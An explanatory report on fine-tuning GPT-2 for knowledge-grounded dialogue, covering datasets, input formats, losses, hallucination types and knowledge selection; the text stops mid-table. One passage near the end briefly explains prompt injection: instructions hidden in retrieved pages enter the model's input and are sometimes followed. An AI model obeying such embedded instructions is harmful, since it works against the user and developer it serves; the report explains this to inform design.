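# Knowledge-grounded dialogue with GPT-2: how it is built, how it invents facts, and how it compares with retrieval

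## What knowledge-grounded dialogue is, and where GPT-2 comes in

Knowledge-grounded dialogue is a natural language processing task in which a system converses with a person and bases its replies on a supplied text or set of facts, such as a sentence from Wikipedia, a news article, the plot of a film, or a few database entries. The knowledge supplied for one reply is called the knowledge snippet. The system also receives the earlier turns of the conversation, called the dialogue history.

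Suppose a user writes, "I love Gouda. Where does the name come from?", and the system receives this snippet: "Gouda is a cheese made from cow's milk, and it takes its name from the Dutch city of Gouda." The system replies that the name comes from the city of Gouda in the Netherlands, where monks first made the cheese in 1725. The first half of the reply restates the snippet. The monks and the year are not in the input, and they are wrong, since people were trading Gouda centuries earlier. Because the reply is one fluent sentence, the user can't tell which half came from the snippet.

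Researchers call an invented fact a hallucination. From 2019, a common way to build knowledge-grounded dialogue systems was to take GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI, and train it further on conversations between people who had snippets of text in front of them. The replies became fluent and often informative, but they also included hallucinations.

### Predicting the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues) introduced GPT-2 with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, built by byte-pair encoding. This method starts with the 256 single bytes and merges sequences that often occur together, so a common word becomes one token and a rare name becomes several. Because the vocabulary includes every single byte, GPT-2 can read and write any string of characters. This helps in grounded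 dialogue, where the important words are often unusual names. In *Wizard of Wikipedia*, Dinan, Roller and colleagues (2018) found that byte-pair tokens made it easier for their models to copy rare words from Wikipedia sentences.

Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

p(x) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

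To generate text, a program picks one token from the model's distribution, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. This is called autoregressive prediction, and the rule for picking the token is called decoding. No step in the loop checks a statement against a source. After the words "first made the cheese in", the model is likely to produce a year, whether or not it is correct.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2020) defined the dialogue task in the same terms in *Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation with Pre-trained Language Models*. The model has to learn P(r | U, D), where U is the dialogue history, D is the knowledge and r is the reply. It generates the reply one token at a time, conditioning each token on the history, the knowledge and the reply so far. The knowledge is simply more text before the reply, so it makes some continuations more likely and others less likely without ruling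 any out.

Training has two stages. In pre-training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, also called weights, on a very large body of general text so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that came next. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of texts of the kind the model should produce. For example, *Neural Path Hunter* (Dziri, Madotto and colleagues, 2021) joined the dialogue history, a few facts and the human reply into one sequence and trained GPT-2 to predict the words of the reply. Pre-training also stores facts in the weights. The papers call these facts parametric knowledge, and this report calls them stored knowledge. The content of a fine-tuned model's reply can therefore come from either the snippet or the weights, and the output does not show which one supplied a given word.

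The usual measure of how well a model predicts is perplexity:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁) )

Here N is the number of tokens in a human-written reference text. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. On WikiText-103, a test set of Wikipedia articles, Radford and colleagues measured 37.50 for their smallest model and 17.48 for their largest. Perplexities are comparable only if they use the same units, because perplexity per word is higher than perplexity per word-piece. Perplexity also measures only how well a model predicts the reference text, so a model with low perplexity can still write false sentences.

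### GPT-2

GPT-2 is a Transformer, a neural network whose layers let each position in a text use information from other positions. Many dialogue systems of the time, including Dinan and colleagues', encoded the input with one part of the network and generated the reply with another. GPT-2 has only the second part, the decoder. It processes a single sequence from left to right, and each position uses information only from those before it. The knowledge, dialogue history and reply must all fit in its window, which holds at most 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 English words.

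GPT-2 comes in four sizes, with 12, 24, 36 and 48 layers. The GPT-2 paper lists them at 117, 345, 762 and 1,542 million parameters. OpenAI later said it had miscounted, and the corrected figures are 124, 355, 774 and 1,558 million. Dialogue papers use both sets of numbers for the same models.

GPT-2's training text, WebText, came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and that had earned at least three points from other users. It contained slightly over eight million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text. Radford and colleagues removed all Wikipedia pages because many test sets draw on them. Most of the dialogue datasets also draw on Wikipedia, so GPT-2 usually had not seen their Wikipedia snippets in that form during pre-training, although other pages may well have carried the same facts.

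OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which listed failures such as repetitive text, abrupt changes of topic and descriptions of fires burning under water. OpenAI released the smallest model immediately but held back the larger versions, fearing that people would use them to produce deceptive or abusive text at scale. It released the next model in May, the third in August and the full model a few months later. Dialogue researchers were working with GPT-2 before the full release. OpenAI's timeline for that spring and summer includes a conversational demo from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, and a paper on using GPT-2 for task-oriented dialogue.

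GPT-2 was a practical choice because anyone could download the weights and fine-tune them, and it already wrote good English, which a model cannot learn from a few thousand conversations alone. Zhao and colleagues argue for adding knowledge with an example about Star Trek. A user says the sequel series never appealed to them as the original had. The human reply mentions six feature films, while DialoGPT, a GPT-2 model that other researchers had fine-tuned on social media conversations, produced "I think it's worth it," which would suit almost any conversation. Datasets with knowledge attached were the obvious way to make replies less bland, but they were small, and models trained only on them did poorly on new topics. Fine-tuning a pre-trained model on one of these datasets seemed likely to reduce blandness and improve replies on new topics.

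GPT-2 is now a small, open research model, far behind current systems. Its successor, GPT-3, was more than a hundred times as large. Much of the detailed work on invented facts in dialogue still uses GPT-2 because researchers can inspect its internals, retrain it cheaply and repeat one another's experiments. It was never fit for uses where the text has to be true. According to its model card, which Hugging Face quotes on its GPT-2 page, such models "do not distinguish fact from fiction".

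### Four datasets of human conversations

Fine-tuning requires conversations in which a person wrote the reply with the knowledge at hand. Four collections of such conversations appear often in the GPT-2 literature. All were written by crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, but under different rules.

*Wizard of Wikipedia* is a dataset of 22,311 dialogues, with 201,999 turns, on 1,365 topics ranging from commuting to Arnold Schwarzenegger. In each dialogue, an apprentice who is curious about a topic and sees no documents talks with a wizard who sees passages from Wikipedia. Before each of the wizard's turns, a search program shows the wizard the opening of the article on the topic and the first paragraphs of up to seven articles for each of the last two turns. The wizard clicks on one sentence, or on an option for using none, and then writes a reply. Dinan and colleagues told the wizards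 to work the sentence into a relevant and engaging answer rather than parrot it. The clicked sentence is the gold knowledge, meaning the text the writer marked as used. A model trained on the dataset takes the wizard's part.

Zhou, Prabhumoye and Black (2018), in *A Dataset for Document Grounded Conversations*, chose a narrower subject. Their dataset, CMU-DoG, contains 4,112 conversations about 30 films. Each film has a document with four sections, one giving basic information and three describing key scenes, which appear on the screen one after another as the chat proceeds. In 2,128 conversations, only one worker sees the document and tries to persuade the other to watch or avoid the film. That worker was told not to use anything else they knew about the film. In the other 1,984, both workers see the document and discuss what they like. CMU-DoG links each turn to the section then on display,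 but nobody marked which sentence the turn drew on, so there is no gold knowledge in the strict sense.

*Topical-Chat* (Gopalakrishnan, Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2023), by contrast, has no fixed roles. Both partners received reading sets about some of 300 popular people, works and other subjects, sorted into eight broad topics such as sports, music and politics. A reading set combines *Washington Post* articles, the openings of Wikipedia articles and "fun facts" from Reddit. The partners sometimes had the same material, sometimes had different fun facts, and sometimes had Wikipedia summaries that were fuller for one than the other. The dataset has about 11,000 conversations of at least 20 turns each. After every message, the writer noted which part of the reading set it drew on, or could answer "Personal Knowledge". A model fine-tuned on replies marked this way therefore has to predict statements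 that have no basis in its input. The other datasets also contain many such statements.

*OpenDialKG* (Moon, Shah and colleagues, 2019) takes its knowledge from Freebase, a knowledge graph, rather than from prose. A knowledge graph stores facts as triples of a subject, a relation and an object, such as "The BFG, written by, Roald Dahl". The filtered version of Freebase used here has about 1.19 million triples. One worker opens the conversation with a given person or title. The other receives a list of related facts, picks the most natural ones and writes a reply around them. The first worker then chooses facts from an updated list. The dataset contains 15,673 dialogues with 91,209 turns. Nearly four in five dialogues are recommendations of films or books, and the rest are chat about sports and music.

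A model can do well on a test because it was trained on the same topics, so some datasets test familiar and unfamiliar topics separately. Wizard of Wikipedia has a "seen" test set, with new dialogues on 533 topics from the training data, and an "unseen" one, with dialogues on 58 topics that appear nowhere else in the dataset. Topical-Chat divides its test data less strictly, into "frequent" and "rare" sets. Each of its conversations touches several subjects, which made a clean separation impossible, so some rare subjects also appear in training. Moon and colleagues split OpenDialKG's dialogues at random, and Zhou and colleagues do not mention holding back any films for testing, so scores on those two datasets are weak evidence of how a model handles unfamiliar topics.

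Dinan and colleagues tested how often a model picks the same sentence as the human wizard. A Transformer without pre-training did so 22.5% of the time on seen topics and 12.2% on unseen ones. Pre-training on Reddit conversations raised these figures to 24.5% and 23.7%, so most of the improvement was on unseen topics. This result came about three months before OpenAI announced GPT-2 and is early evidence that pre-training would help grounded dialogue.

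Gopalakrishnan and colleagues found a similar gap with a small Transformer that received a knowledge sentence. Its perplexity was 33.8 on frequent subjects and 43.6 on rare ones. Their results are also a reason to be wary of perplexity as a measure. On frequent subjects, adding the knowledge sentence worsened perplexity from 29.8 to 33.8, but the word overlap between the model's replies and the human ones rose from 0.16 to 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1.

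### Unsupported statements and false statements

The invented half of the Gouda reply was unsupported by the snippet and also false. A statement is unsupported if a reader cannot infer it from the supplied knowledge, even if it is true. A reply is faithful if every claim in it follows from the supplied knowledge, so a faithful reply can still be false if that knowledge is wrong.

| Snippet | Statement in the reply | Supported? | True? |
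|---|---|---|---|
| Gouda takes its name from the Dutch city of Gouda. | The name comes from a Dutch city. | Yes | Yes |
| Gouda takes its name from the *Belgian* city of Gouda. (an error in the source) | The name comes from a Belgian city. | Yes | No |
| Gouda takes its name from the Dutch city of Gouda. | The city of Gouda is in the province of South Holland. | No | Yes |
| Gouda takes its name from the Dutch city of Gouda. | Monks first made Gouda in 1725. | No | No |

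Much of the GPT-2 work checks whether the snippet supports the reply, partly because this is easier than checking whether the reply is true. An annotator needs only the snippet, the conversation and the reply, whereas checking truth may require research on any subject. Other papers use "hallucination" to mean falsehood. *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (Shuster, Poff and colleagues, 2021), a study of systems that search for their own documents, describes hallucinations as plausible-looking statements that are factually incorrect. Its example is a biography that GPT-3 wrote of Kyunghyun Cho, a machine-learning researcher at New York University. The biography described him as a former champion at the board game Go and the winner of several prizes. Cho himself pointed out the false parts. GPT-3 had no snippet in that conversation, so the biography could only be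 checked for truth.

The dialogue papers distinguish two kinds of unsupported statement. An extrinsic hallucination adds material that is absent from the supplied knowledge, like the monks and the year 1725. An intrinsic hallucination misuses or contradicts material that is there. For example, "The city of Gouda takes its name from the cheese" adds nothing new but reverses the relation. Dziri and colleagues define both kinds for knowledge graphs, using the part of the graph within a fixed number of steps of the subject under discussion. A reply is extrinsic if it adds a span of text that matches no valid triple in that part of the graph, and intrinsic if it misuses a subject or object so that no direct path connects the two. They created artificial intrinsic examples by swapping the subject and object of a fact, which turned "Crescendo was written by Becca Fitzpatrick" into a statement that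 the novel wrote Fitzpatrick.

The terms have since shifted in work on large language models. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, separates factuality (correctness) from faithfulness (adherence to the input), which matches the distinction between false and unsupported. But Cossio uses "extrinsic" for output that is inconsistent with the training data or with reality. By that definition, the true remark about South Holland is not a hallucination, although it is an extrinsic hallucination as the dialogue papers use the term.

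Even under the older definition, how a reply is judged depends on how much knowledge counts as supplied. Dziri and colleagues include a conversation about Roald Dahl in which GPT-2's input contained two facts, that Dahl wrote *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory* and that the book is a fantasy. The model replied that he "also wrote The Time Machine and The Invisible Man", both novels by H. G. Wells. This claim is extrinsic and false by any standard. If the reply had named *The BFG* instead, it would have been true and supported by the surrounding region of the graph, but not by the two facts in the model's input.

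## Joining knowledge and conversation into one input sequence

Because GPT-2 processes a single sequence, a developer has to join the snippet, the two speakers' turns and the reply into one. GPT-2 dialogue systems differ in how they order and label these pieces and in which tokens count towards the training loss.

### TransferTransfo

An influential early version came from ConvAI2, a 2018 chatbot competition. Its dataset, PersonaChat, contains conversations between crowdworkers who each received a short profile, or persona, with sentences such as "I like to ski" and "I hate Mexican food". A persona is a simple kind of supplied knowledge, because the reply is meant to agree with it.

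In *TransferTransfo*, Wolf, Sanh and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned GPT-2's predecessor, GPT, on conversations from the Persona-Chat dataset. The model has 12 layers and accepts at most 512 tokens, half of GPT-2's window. For each reply, they joined all the current speaker's persona sentences (usually four to six), the last three to five turns of the conversation, and the reply itself into one sequence, in that order.

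A Transformer works on vectors, so the program first converts each token into a list of 768 numbers called an embedding. TransferTransfo adds three embeddings together for every token:

input vector = word embedding + position embedding + dialogue-state embedding

The word embedding represents the token, and the position embedding represents its place in the sequence. GPT had learned both in pre-training. The dialogue-state embedding is new, and the model learns it during fine-tuning. It has one of three values, depending on whether the token belongs to a persona sentence, a turn by person 1 or a turn by person 2. The program adds the three vectors, so the result still has 768 numbers and GPT's layers need no change to process it.

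Separator tokens between the pieces would label them more simply. Hugging Face's tutorial on the same system, *How to build a State-of-the-Art Conversational AI with Transfer Learning*, argues that separators only weakly indicate which piece a word belongs to, so every token should carry its own label. The evidence for this is thin. *Large-Scale Transfer Learning for Natural Language Generation* (Golovanov, Kurbanov and colleagues, 2019) compared GPT with and without the extra embeddings on PersonaChat. BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a reply shares with the human one, was 2.56 with them and 2.54 without. METEOR, a similar score that also accepts synonyms, was slightly lower with them.

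The order of the persona sentences has no meaning, but ordinary position embeddings would still record it. Wolf and colleagues therefore reused the same positions for each persona sentence, so "I like to ski" and "I hate Mexican food" both start at position 1. This reduces the effect of order but doesn't remove it, because GPT processes text from left to right and its representation of a later sentence can still depend on earlier ones. They also mention the alternative of adding copies of the training dialogues with the persona sentences shuffled.

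TransferTransfo also has a second training loss, for recognising the right reply. The program takes the human reply and two to six distractors, which are replies drawn at random from elsewhere in the dataset. It appends each one to the same persona and history, followed by a special closing token. A small classifier converts the model's final vector at the closing token into a score, s, and the loss is

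L(next) = −log( exp(s of the human reply) / Σ exp(s of each candidate) )

The total loss is this quantity plus twice the loss for predicting the next token. Predicting the next token depends heavily on the last few words, whereas choosing among whole replies requires the model to compare a reply with the persona and the conversation. The classifier also helped rank candidate replies during generation. When Wolf and colleagues gave its score more weight, replies followed the persona more closely but became less varied.

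On the competition's private test set, TransferTransfo had a perplexity of 16.28, compared with 29.8 for the best baseline. It picked the human reply out of 20 candidates 80.7% of the time, compared with 55.2%. Wolf and colleagues caution that the low perplexity may be partly due to stock greetings and replies that copy words from the persona, both of which are easy to predict.

### The same format with GPT-2

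Rashkin, Reitter and colleagues (2021), in *Increasing Faithfulness in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue with Controllable Features*, used a simpler version of the format for Wizard of Wikipedia. The gold knowledge, which they call evidence, replaces the persona at the start of the sequence. The dialogue history follows, with special speaker tokens between turns, and the reply comes last. Token-type embeddings mark each token as evidence, speaker 1 or speaker 2, as the dialogue-state embeddings do in TransferTransfo. The model is trained without a loss for choosing among replies. If the sequence exceeds GPT-2's limit of 1,024 tokens, the program cuts earlier turns. Rashkin and colleagues also tried placing control tokens, which request a style of reply, before the evidence.

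The training set contains 73,571 wizard replies. Each comes with the sentence the wizard clicked, so the model never has to search for knowledge. This makes the task easier than a deployed system's, but it also makes errors easier to diagnose, since a bad search can't have caused them.

Knowledge graphs need one more step because their facts are triples, which must be converted to text. The simplest method is to write the three parts with spaces between them, as in "Crescendo written by Becca Fitzpatrick". Dziri and colleagues did this when they prepared triples for an automatic measure of faithfulness. Their GPT-2 model received up to three turns of history, followed by the triples. They kept only the OpenDialKG replies that had facts attached, which left 23,314 training examples. Converting a triple to text removes the graph's structure, so the model has to work out who wrote what from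 the word order and the relation.

### A worked example

This example uses a slightly longer version of the Gouda snippet: "Gouda is a mild, creamy, yellow cheese made from cow's milk, and it takes its name from the old Dutch city of Gouda." The user writes, "I love Gouda. Where does the name come from?", and the human reply in the training data is "A Dutch city". For simplicity, the example counts each word and punctuation mark as one token, although GPT-2's tokenizer would split some of the words. The snippet then has 27 tokens, which is a realistic length. *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models* (Dziri, Milton and colleagues, 2022) gives a length of 27 words for Wizard of Wikipedia snippets, compared with 215 for CMU-DoG and 300 for Topical-Chat.

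The complete sequence has 44 tokens. Dots separate the tokens below, and italics show special tokens.

| | Snippet | User's turn | Start of reply | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Gouda · is · a · mild · , · creamy · , · yellow · cheese · made · from · cow's · milk · , · and · it · takes · its · name · from · the · old · Dutch · city · of · Gouda · . | *user marker* · I · love · Gouda · . · Where · does · the · name · come · from · ? | *system marker* | A · Dutch · city · *end marker* |
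| Segment label | knowledge, 27 times | user, 12 times | system | system, 4 times |
| Positions | 1 to 27 | 28 to 39 | 40 | 41 to 44 |
| Loss mask | 0, 27 times | 0, 12 times | 0 | 1 · 1 · 1 · 1 |

"Dutch" appears at position 23, in the snippet, and at position 42, in the reply. Both occurrences have the same word embedding, but their position and segment embeddings differ, so the model receives two different vectors.

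The loss mask restricts training to the reply. GPT-2 produces a prediction at every position, including those in the snippet, but the program ignores any prediction whose target has a 0 in the mask. Each prediction is for the following token, so the output at position 40 predicts "A" at position 41. The end marker has a 1 because the model also has to learn when to stop.

Rashkin and colleagues minimise the cross-entropy of the reply:

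L = −(1/n) × Σ log p(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, x, e)

Here y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the human reply, x is the dialogue history and e is the evidence. Suppose the model assigns these probabilities to the four tokens:

| Token of the human reply | Probability | −log p |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 1.386 |
| Dutch | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| city | 0.80 | 0.223 |
| *end marker* | 0.40 | 0.916 |

The sum is 3.219 (using natural logarithms and rounding at the end), and dividing by four gives a loss of 0.805. The reply's perplexity is the exponential of the loss, about 2.24. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss over many replies.

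The designer chooses the mask. In *Pretrained Language Models for Dialogue Generation with Multiple Input Sources*, Cao, Bi and colleagues (2020) also trained their GPT-2 model to predict the persona and the history, with a separate weight on each part of the loss. This trains the model to produce text like the snippet, but it still doesn't test whether the reply agrees with the snippet.

### What each token can draw on

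Information moves between positions through attention. For each position, the model computes a query vector, and it compares this with a key vector from every position it may use. The better the match, the more of that position's value vector it mixes into the result. With the queries, keys and values stacked as matrices Q, K and V, and d as the length of a key vector, one attention step is

softmax( QKᵀ / √d + M ) V

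M is the causal mask. Its entries are 0 where a position attends to itself or an earlier position, and minus infinity where it would attend to a later one. The softmax turns minus infinity into a weight of exactly zero, so no position uses information from later tokens. The mask also makes training efficient, because the prediction for "Dutch" can't use "Dutch" itself and the program can therefore feed in the whole human reply and compute all four predictions in one pass.

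In the example, when the model processes the system marker at position 40, it can use all 39 tokens before it, including the whole snippet and the user's question. At "cheese", in position 9, it can use only the first nine tokens. The model therefore processes the snippet without any information about the question, and has to connect the two at later positions. Dziri and colleagues' knowledge-graph model puts the history first, so it processes the question without the triples but can use the question when it reaches them. In either order, the model can use both when it generates the reply.

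The model can attend to the snippet, but the attention formula does not give it priority over the user's words, the system's earlier turns or the unfinished reply. The segment embedding labels a token as knowledge, and during training the model may learn that copying from tokens with this label often lowers the loss. It learns this only to the extent that the human replies in the training data follow their snippets.

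Suppose the crowdworker had written "A lovely city" instead, and the model gave "lovely" a probability of 0.02 and "Dutch" 0.50. The loss at this token is −log 0.02, or 3.91, much higher than the 0.69 for "Dutch". For cross-entropy, the gradient on a token's raw score is its probability minus 1 if the human wrote that token, and its probability otherwise. So it is −0.98 for "lovely" and +0.50 for "Dutch". The update raises the score of "lovely", which isn't in the snippet, and lowers the score of "Dutch", which is. The formula has no term for whether a word follows from the evidence. Dziri, Milton and colleagues make the more general point that conversational models learn to mimic their training data, which is a different aim from faithfulness.

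A model can also copy from the snippet and still get the answer wrong. In an example from Rashkin and colleagues, a user asks whether the boxer George Foreman invented the grill that carries his name. The evidence credits the concept to Michael Boehm, of Batavia, Illinois. GPT-2 replied that "he did and it was created by michael boehm". The name is correct, but "he did" contradicts the rest of the reply, even though it fits the conversation well enough.

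### Keeping the document and the history apart

An encoder-decoder model provides a different way to supply several texts. The encoder turns the input into vectors without a causal mask, so each input token can use information from the tokens on both sides of it. The decoder then generates the reply using those vectors through cross-attention, in which the queries come from the reply and the keys and values come from the input. A designer can add a separate cross-attention step for each text.

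Golovanov and colleagues built such a model from two copies of the first GPT. Its decoder attended separately to the persona, the history and the reply so far, and averaged the results. Its BLEU score was 2.77, slightly above the concatenated model's 2.56. But the concatenated model reused more words from the history, while the model with separate attention reused more from the persona. Golovanov and colleagues suggest that a single sequence suits a conversation, which has an order, better than an unordered set of facts.

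Cao and colleagues repeated the comparison with the smallest GPT-2, and had people rate replies from 200 dialogues.

| Source of the reply | BLEU | Relevance to the history (1 to 3) | Consistency with the persona (0 or 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, one joined sequence | 2.27 | 2.385 | 0.548 |
| GPT-2, separate attention, averaged | 3.21 | 2.149 | 0.648 |
| GPT-2, separate attention, one learned weight per text and layer | 3.95 | 2.355 | 0.595 |
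| Human | – | 2.645 | 0.598 |

Averaging made replies more consistent with the persona but less relevant to the conversation. These replies scored even higher on consistency than human ones, which suggests that the model brought up its persona more than a person would. Learned weights recovered most of the lost relevance. They helped most in conversations of more than nine turns, where raters preferred the weighted models in 39.7% of cases and the joined sequence in 24.8%. With three turns or fewer, raters preferred the joined sequence, by 32.2% to 24.1%.

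Personas are only a few simple sentences, so these results may not carry over to encyclopedia text. Prabhumoye, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021), in *Focused Attention Improves Document-Grounded Generation*, tested the idea on CMU-DoG and Wizard of Wikipedia. They started from BART, a pre-trained encoder-decoder, and objected that joining the texts leaves the model without an explicit distinction between context and document. Their model, DoHA (short for Document Headed Attention), encodes the input twice. With c for the dialogue history and d for the document, the two encodings are

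h_c = Encoder(c)
h_d = Encoder([c; d])

The document's encoding thus takes the conversation into account, unlike a snippet at the start of GPT-2's sequence. Each layer of the decoder then works in four steps:

1. Self-attention over the reply so far.
2. Cross-attention to h_c, the history.
3. Cross-attention to h_d, the document, using the output of step 2 as the query.
4. A feed-forward network, which processes each position separately.

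Only step 3 is new to BART. Its weights start as a copy of step 2's pretrained weights, and fine-tuning then adapts them to documents.

Prabhumoye and colleagues compared DoHA with BART on a joined input and with an intermediate model, CoDR. CoDR uses the same two encodings as DoHA but concatenates them and applies one shared cross-attention to the result. The scores below are BLEU-4, which counts matching sequences of up to four words.

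| Test set | BART, joined input | CoDR | DoHA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMU-DoG | 16.91 | 20.68 | 20.90 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia, seen topics | 7.75 | 8.18 | 8.18 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia, unseen topics | 6.23 | 6.35 | 6.60 |

On CMU-DoG, CoDR achieves nearly all of the improvement, so most of it comes from encoding the input twice rather than from the separate attention step. The gains on Wizard of Wikipedia are small. Human judges were asked which reply used information from the document and suited the conversation. They also preferred DoHA on CMU-DoG, choosing it 34.4% of the time and BART 23.3%, with no preference in the remaining cases. On Wizard of Wikipedia, the models tied on seen topics and BART was slightly ahead on unseen ones. Those judgments are noisy because the judges had to check each reply against seven passages.

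None of this tests DoHA directly against GPT-2, because the baseline is BART. DoHA's separate attention step makes the document easier to use, but the model trains on the same kind of cross-entropy loss, which rewards matching the human's reply whether or not the document supports it. In a later comparison by Dziri and colleagues, DoHA hallucinated less often than GPT-2 but still hallucinated in most of its replies.

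### What remains in current chat models

Current chat models still take a conversation as one sequence. Developers of open-weight models usually publish a chat template, a rule that turns a list of messages into a single string. Special tokens mark where each turn begins and who is speaking: the developer (in a system message), the user, the assistant or, in many models, an external tool. A supplied document goes into one of these turns as ordinary text. The model writes its reply after the marker that opens the assistant's turn, as GPT-2 does after the system marker in the worked example. When developers fine-tune on sample conversations, they commonly still apply the loss only to the assistant's tokens.

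Most models have dropped the extra embeddings and use only role markers for labelling. Many have also replaced learned position embeddings with rotary embeddings, which rotate the query and key vectors so that their match depends on the distance between the two tokens. The loss for picking the right next utterance is no longer standard.

After this stage, developers usually train the model further with rewards. These can favour replies that stick to a supplied document, or that put the developer's instructions above text from a web page, which the cross-entropy loss doesn't do by itself. The model learns these preferences in training, but the input format doesn't enforce them. This is one reason prompt injection works. An instruction hidden in a retrieved page enters the same sequence as everything else, and the model sometimes follows it.

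## Choosing knowledge that fits the model's window

In the worked example, GPT-2 received one sentence that a person had picked. A working system receives every passage the search program found for the turn. In Wizard of Wikipedia, Zhao and colleagues counted an average of 61.2 sentences, or 1,625.6 tokens, which exceeds GPT-2's limit of 1,024 tokens. The sentence the wizard used makes up roughly 2% of this text.

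The simplest remedy is to join the knowledge and the conversation and cut whatever goes over the limit. This needs no extra model, but it ignores relevance and may remove the one useful sentence. Dropping the oldest turns works when the knowledge is a single sentence, as it was for Rashkin and colleagues. Here the average knowledge text overflows the window even with no conversation, so dropping turns isn't enough. It may also remove the words a later pronoun refers to. The remaining option is knowledge selection, choosing a few of the candidate sentences and giving GPT-2 only those.

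### KnowledGPT

Zhao and colleagues' system, KnowledGPT, puts a selector in front of the smallest GPT-2. The selector uses BERT, a pre-trained encoder from Google, and works as follows:

1. For each candidate sentence dᵢ, the program joins the dialogue history and the sentence, runs BERT on the pair, and keeps the output vector at the opening token, eᵢ.
2. It scores each sentence using a state vector sₜ, which carries information about the sentences chosen so far. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

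   αₜ,ᵢ = vᵀ tanh( Wₑeᵢ + Wₛsₜ + b )

3. It takes the most probable sentence and updates the state with an LSTM, a small recurrent network.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it picks a special "stop" vector or reaches a set limit.

The limit was one sentence for Wizard of Wikipedia and two for CMU-DoG, so the sequential design was of little use on Wizard of Wikipedia.

CMU-DoG has no gold knowledge, so Zhao and colleagues trained the selector without human labels on both datasets. They made pseudo-labels from the human reply, using F1, a measure of word overlap. F1 is twice the number of words two texts share, divided by their combined length. The program ranks the candidates by their F1 with the reply r. It then joins the best one, the best two and so on, and keeps the number of sentences that gives the highest score:

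m = argmaxₜ F1( d₁ … dₜ , r )

Suppose the reply is "Gouda takes its name from a Dutch city". The candidate "The cheese is named after the Dutch city of Gouda" shares three words with it, which gives an F1 of 6/18, or 0.33. "Farmers in the Netherlands have made Gouda for centuries" shares one word and scores 0.12. Joining the two lowers the score to 6/27, or 0.22, so the program keeps only the first.

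The method works because a reply makes its source much easier to identify. In *Sequential Latent Knowledge Selection for Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue* (Kim, Ahn and Kim, 2020), people looked at 20 dialogues and guessed which source sentence the wizard had used in each. They were right 17.1% of the time from the conversation alone and 83.7% when they also had the reply.

After a warm-up on the pseudo-labels, training alternates between the selector and GPT-2. In the reinforcement step, the selector samples some sentences and GPT-2 writes a reply from them. The reward R is that reply's F1 with the human one, and b is the average reward:

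L(selector) = −(1/N) Σᵢ (Rᵢ − b) Σₜ log P(sentence chosen at step t)

A choice that leads to a better reply than average becomes more probable. The curriculum step prepares GPT-2 for the selector's mistakes. For each example, the program draws a number z, which is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise:

L(GPT-2) = −(1/N) Σᵢ [ zᵢ log P(rᵢ | Uᵢ, pseudo-label sentences) + (1 − zᵢ) log P(rᵢ | Uᵢ, selected sentences) ]

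Here U is the dialogue history. The value of p starts at 1 and shrinks during training, so GPT-2 gradually moves from the pseudo-labels to the selector's own choices. This can make GPT-2 less faithful, because when the selector picks the wrong sentence, the loss still trains GPT-2 to produce the human reply, even though the facts in that reply may be missing from the input.

The pseudo-labels matter most on Wizard of Wikipedia. Removing them lowered F1 on seen topics from 22.0 to 18.3 (on a scale of 0 to 100), while removing the two alternating steps lowered it to 20.4.

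### Selection against truncation

Zhao and colleagues compared KnowledGPT with a GPT-2 that received the joined text, cut off at the model's input limit. For Wizard of Wikipedia, they placed the gold sentence at random among the other candidates and averaged the results over eight shuffles. The cutoff removed the gold sentence in 53% of test cases. Three raters also scored replies to 300 examples from each test set.

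| Test set | Model | Perplexity | F1 | Knowledge relevance (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia, seen | Truncated GPT-2 | 14.6 | 18.7 | 1.22 |
| | KnowledGPT | 19.2 | 22.0 | 1.71 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia, unseen | Truncated GPT-2 | 16.9 | 18.3 | 1.20 |
| | KnowledGPT | 22.3 | 20.5 | 1.68 |
| CMU-DoG | Truncated GPT-2 | 18.6 | 10.8 | 1.06 |
| | KnowledGPT | 20.6 | 13.5 | 1.50 |

The two models were about equally fluent, but KnowledGPT used the knowledge much better. The relevance scores for Wizard of Wikipedia are somewhat uncertain because raters saw only the gold knowledge. They could have marked a reply as irrelevant when it was based on another good candidate.

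Truncated GPT-2 nevertheless had better perplexity on all three test sets. Its input contained the gold sentence in 47% of the Wizard of Wikipedia cases, whereas KnowledGPT's single choice was the gold sentence only about a quarter of the time. A model can predict the human reply well by spreading its probability over continuations from several sentences, but it has to commit to one when it writes a reply. Zhao and colleagues' results support this explanation. When they raised the limit on KnowledGPT's selection from one sentence to two and then three, perplexity on seen topics improved from 19.2 to 18.2 and then 17.2, while F1 fell from 22.0 to 21.3 and then 21.1.

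A model can even get a good perplexity without being given any knowledge. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the 345-million-parameter DialoGPT on the conversations alone, and its perplexity on seen topics was 16.0. KnowledGPT with a GPT-2 of the same size had almost the same perplexity, 16.1, but a higher F1, 22.0 compared with 17.9.

On CMU-DoG, the knowledge was never longer than 502 tokens, so truncation removed none of it. Zhao and colleagues attribute truncated GPT-2's poor result there to the irrelevant sentences. That explains only part of KnowledGPT's 2.7-point F1 advantage, because KnowledGPT also had the extra training steps. Without them its F1 was 11.7, so selection alone accounts for about a third of the advantage.

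Their more direct test always kept the gold sentence in the input and raised the token limit, which let in more of the other candidates. These are the results on seen topics:

| Input limit (tokens) | Gold sentence's share of the knowledge | Perplexity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 62.3% | 10.8 | 30.9 |
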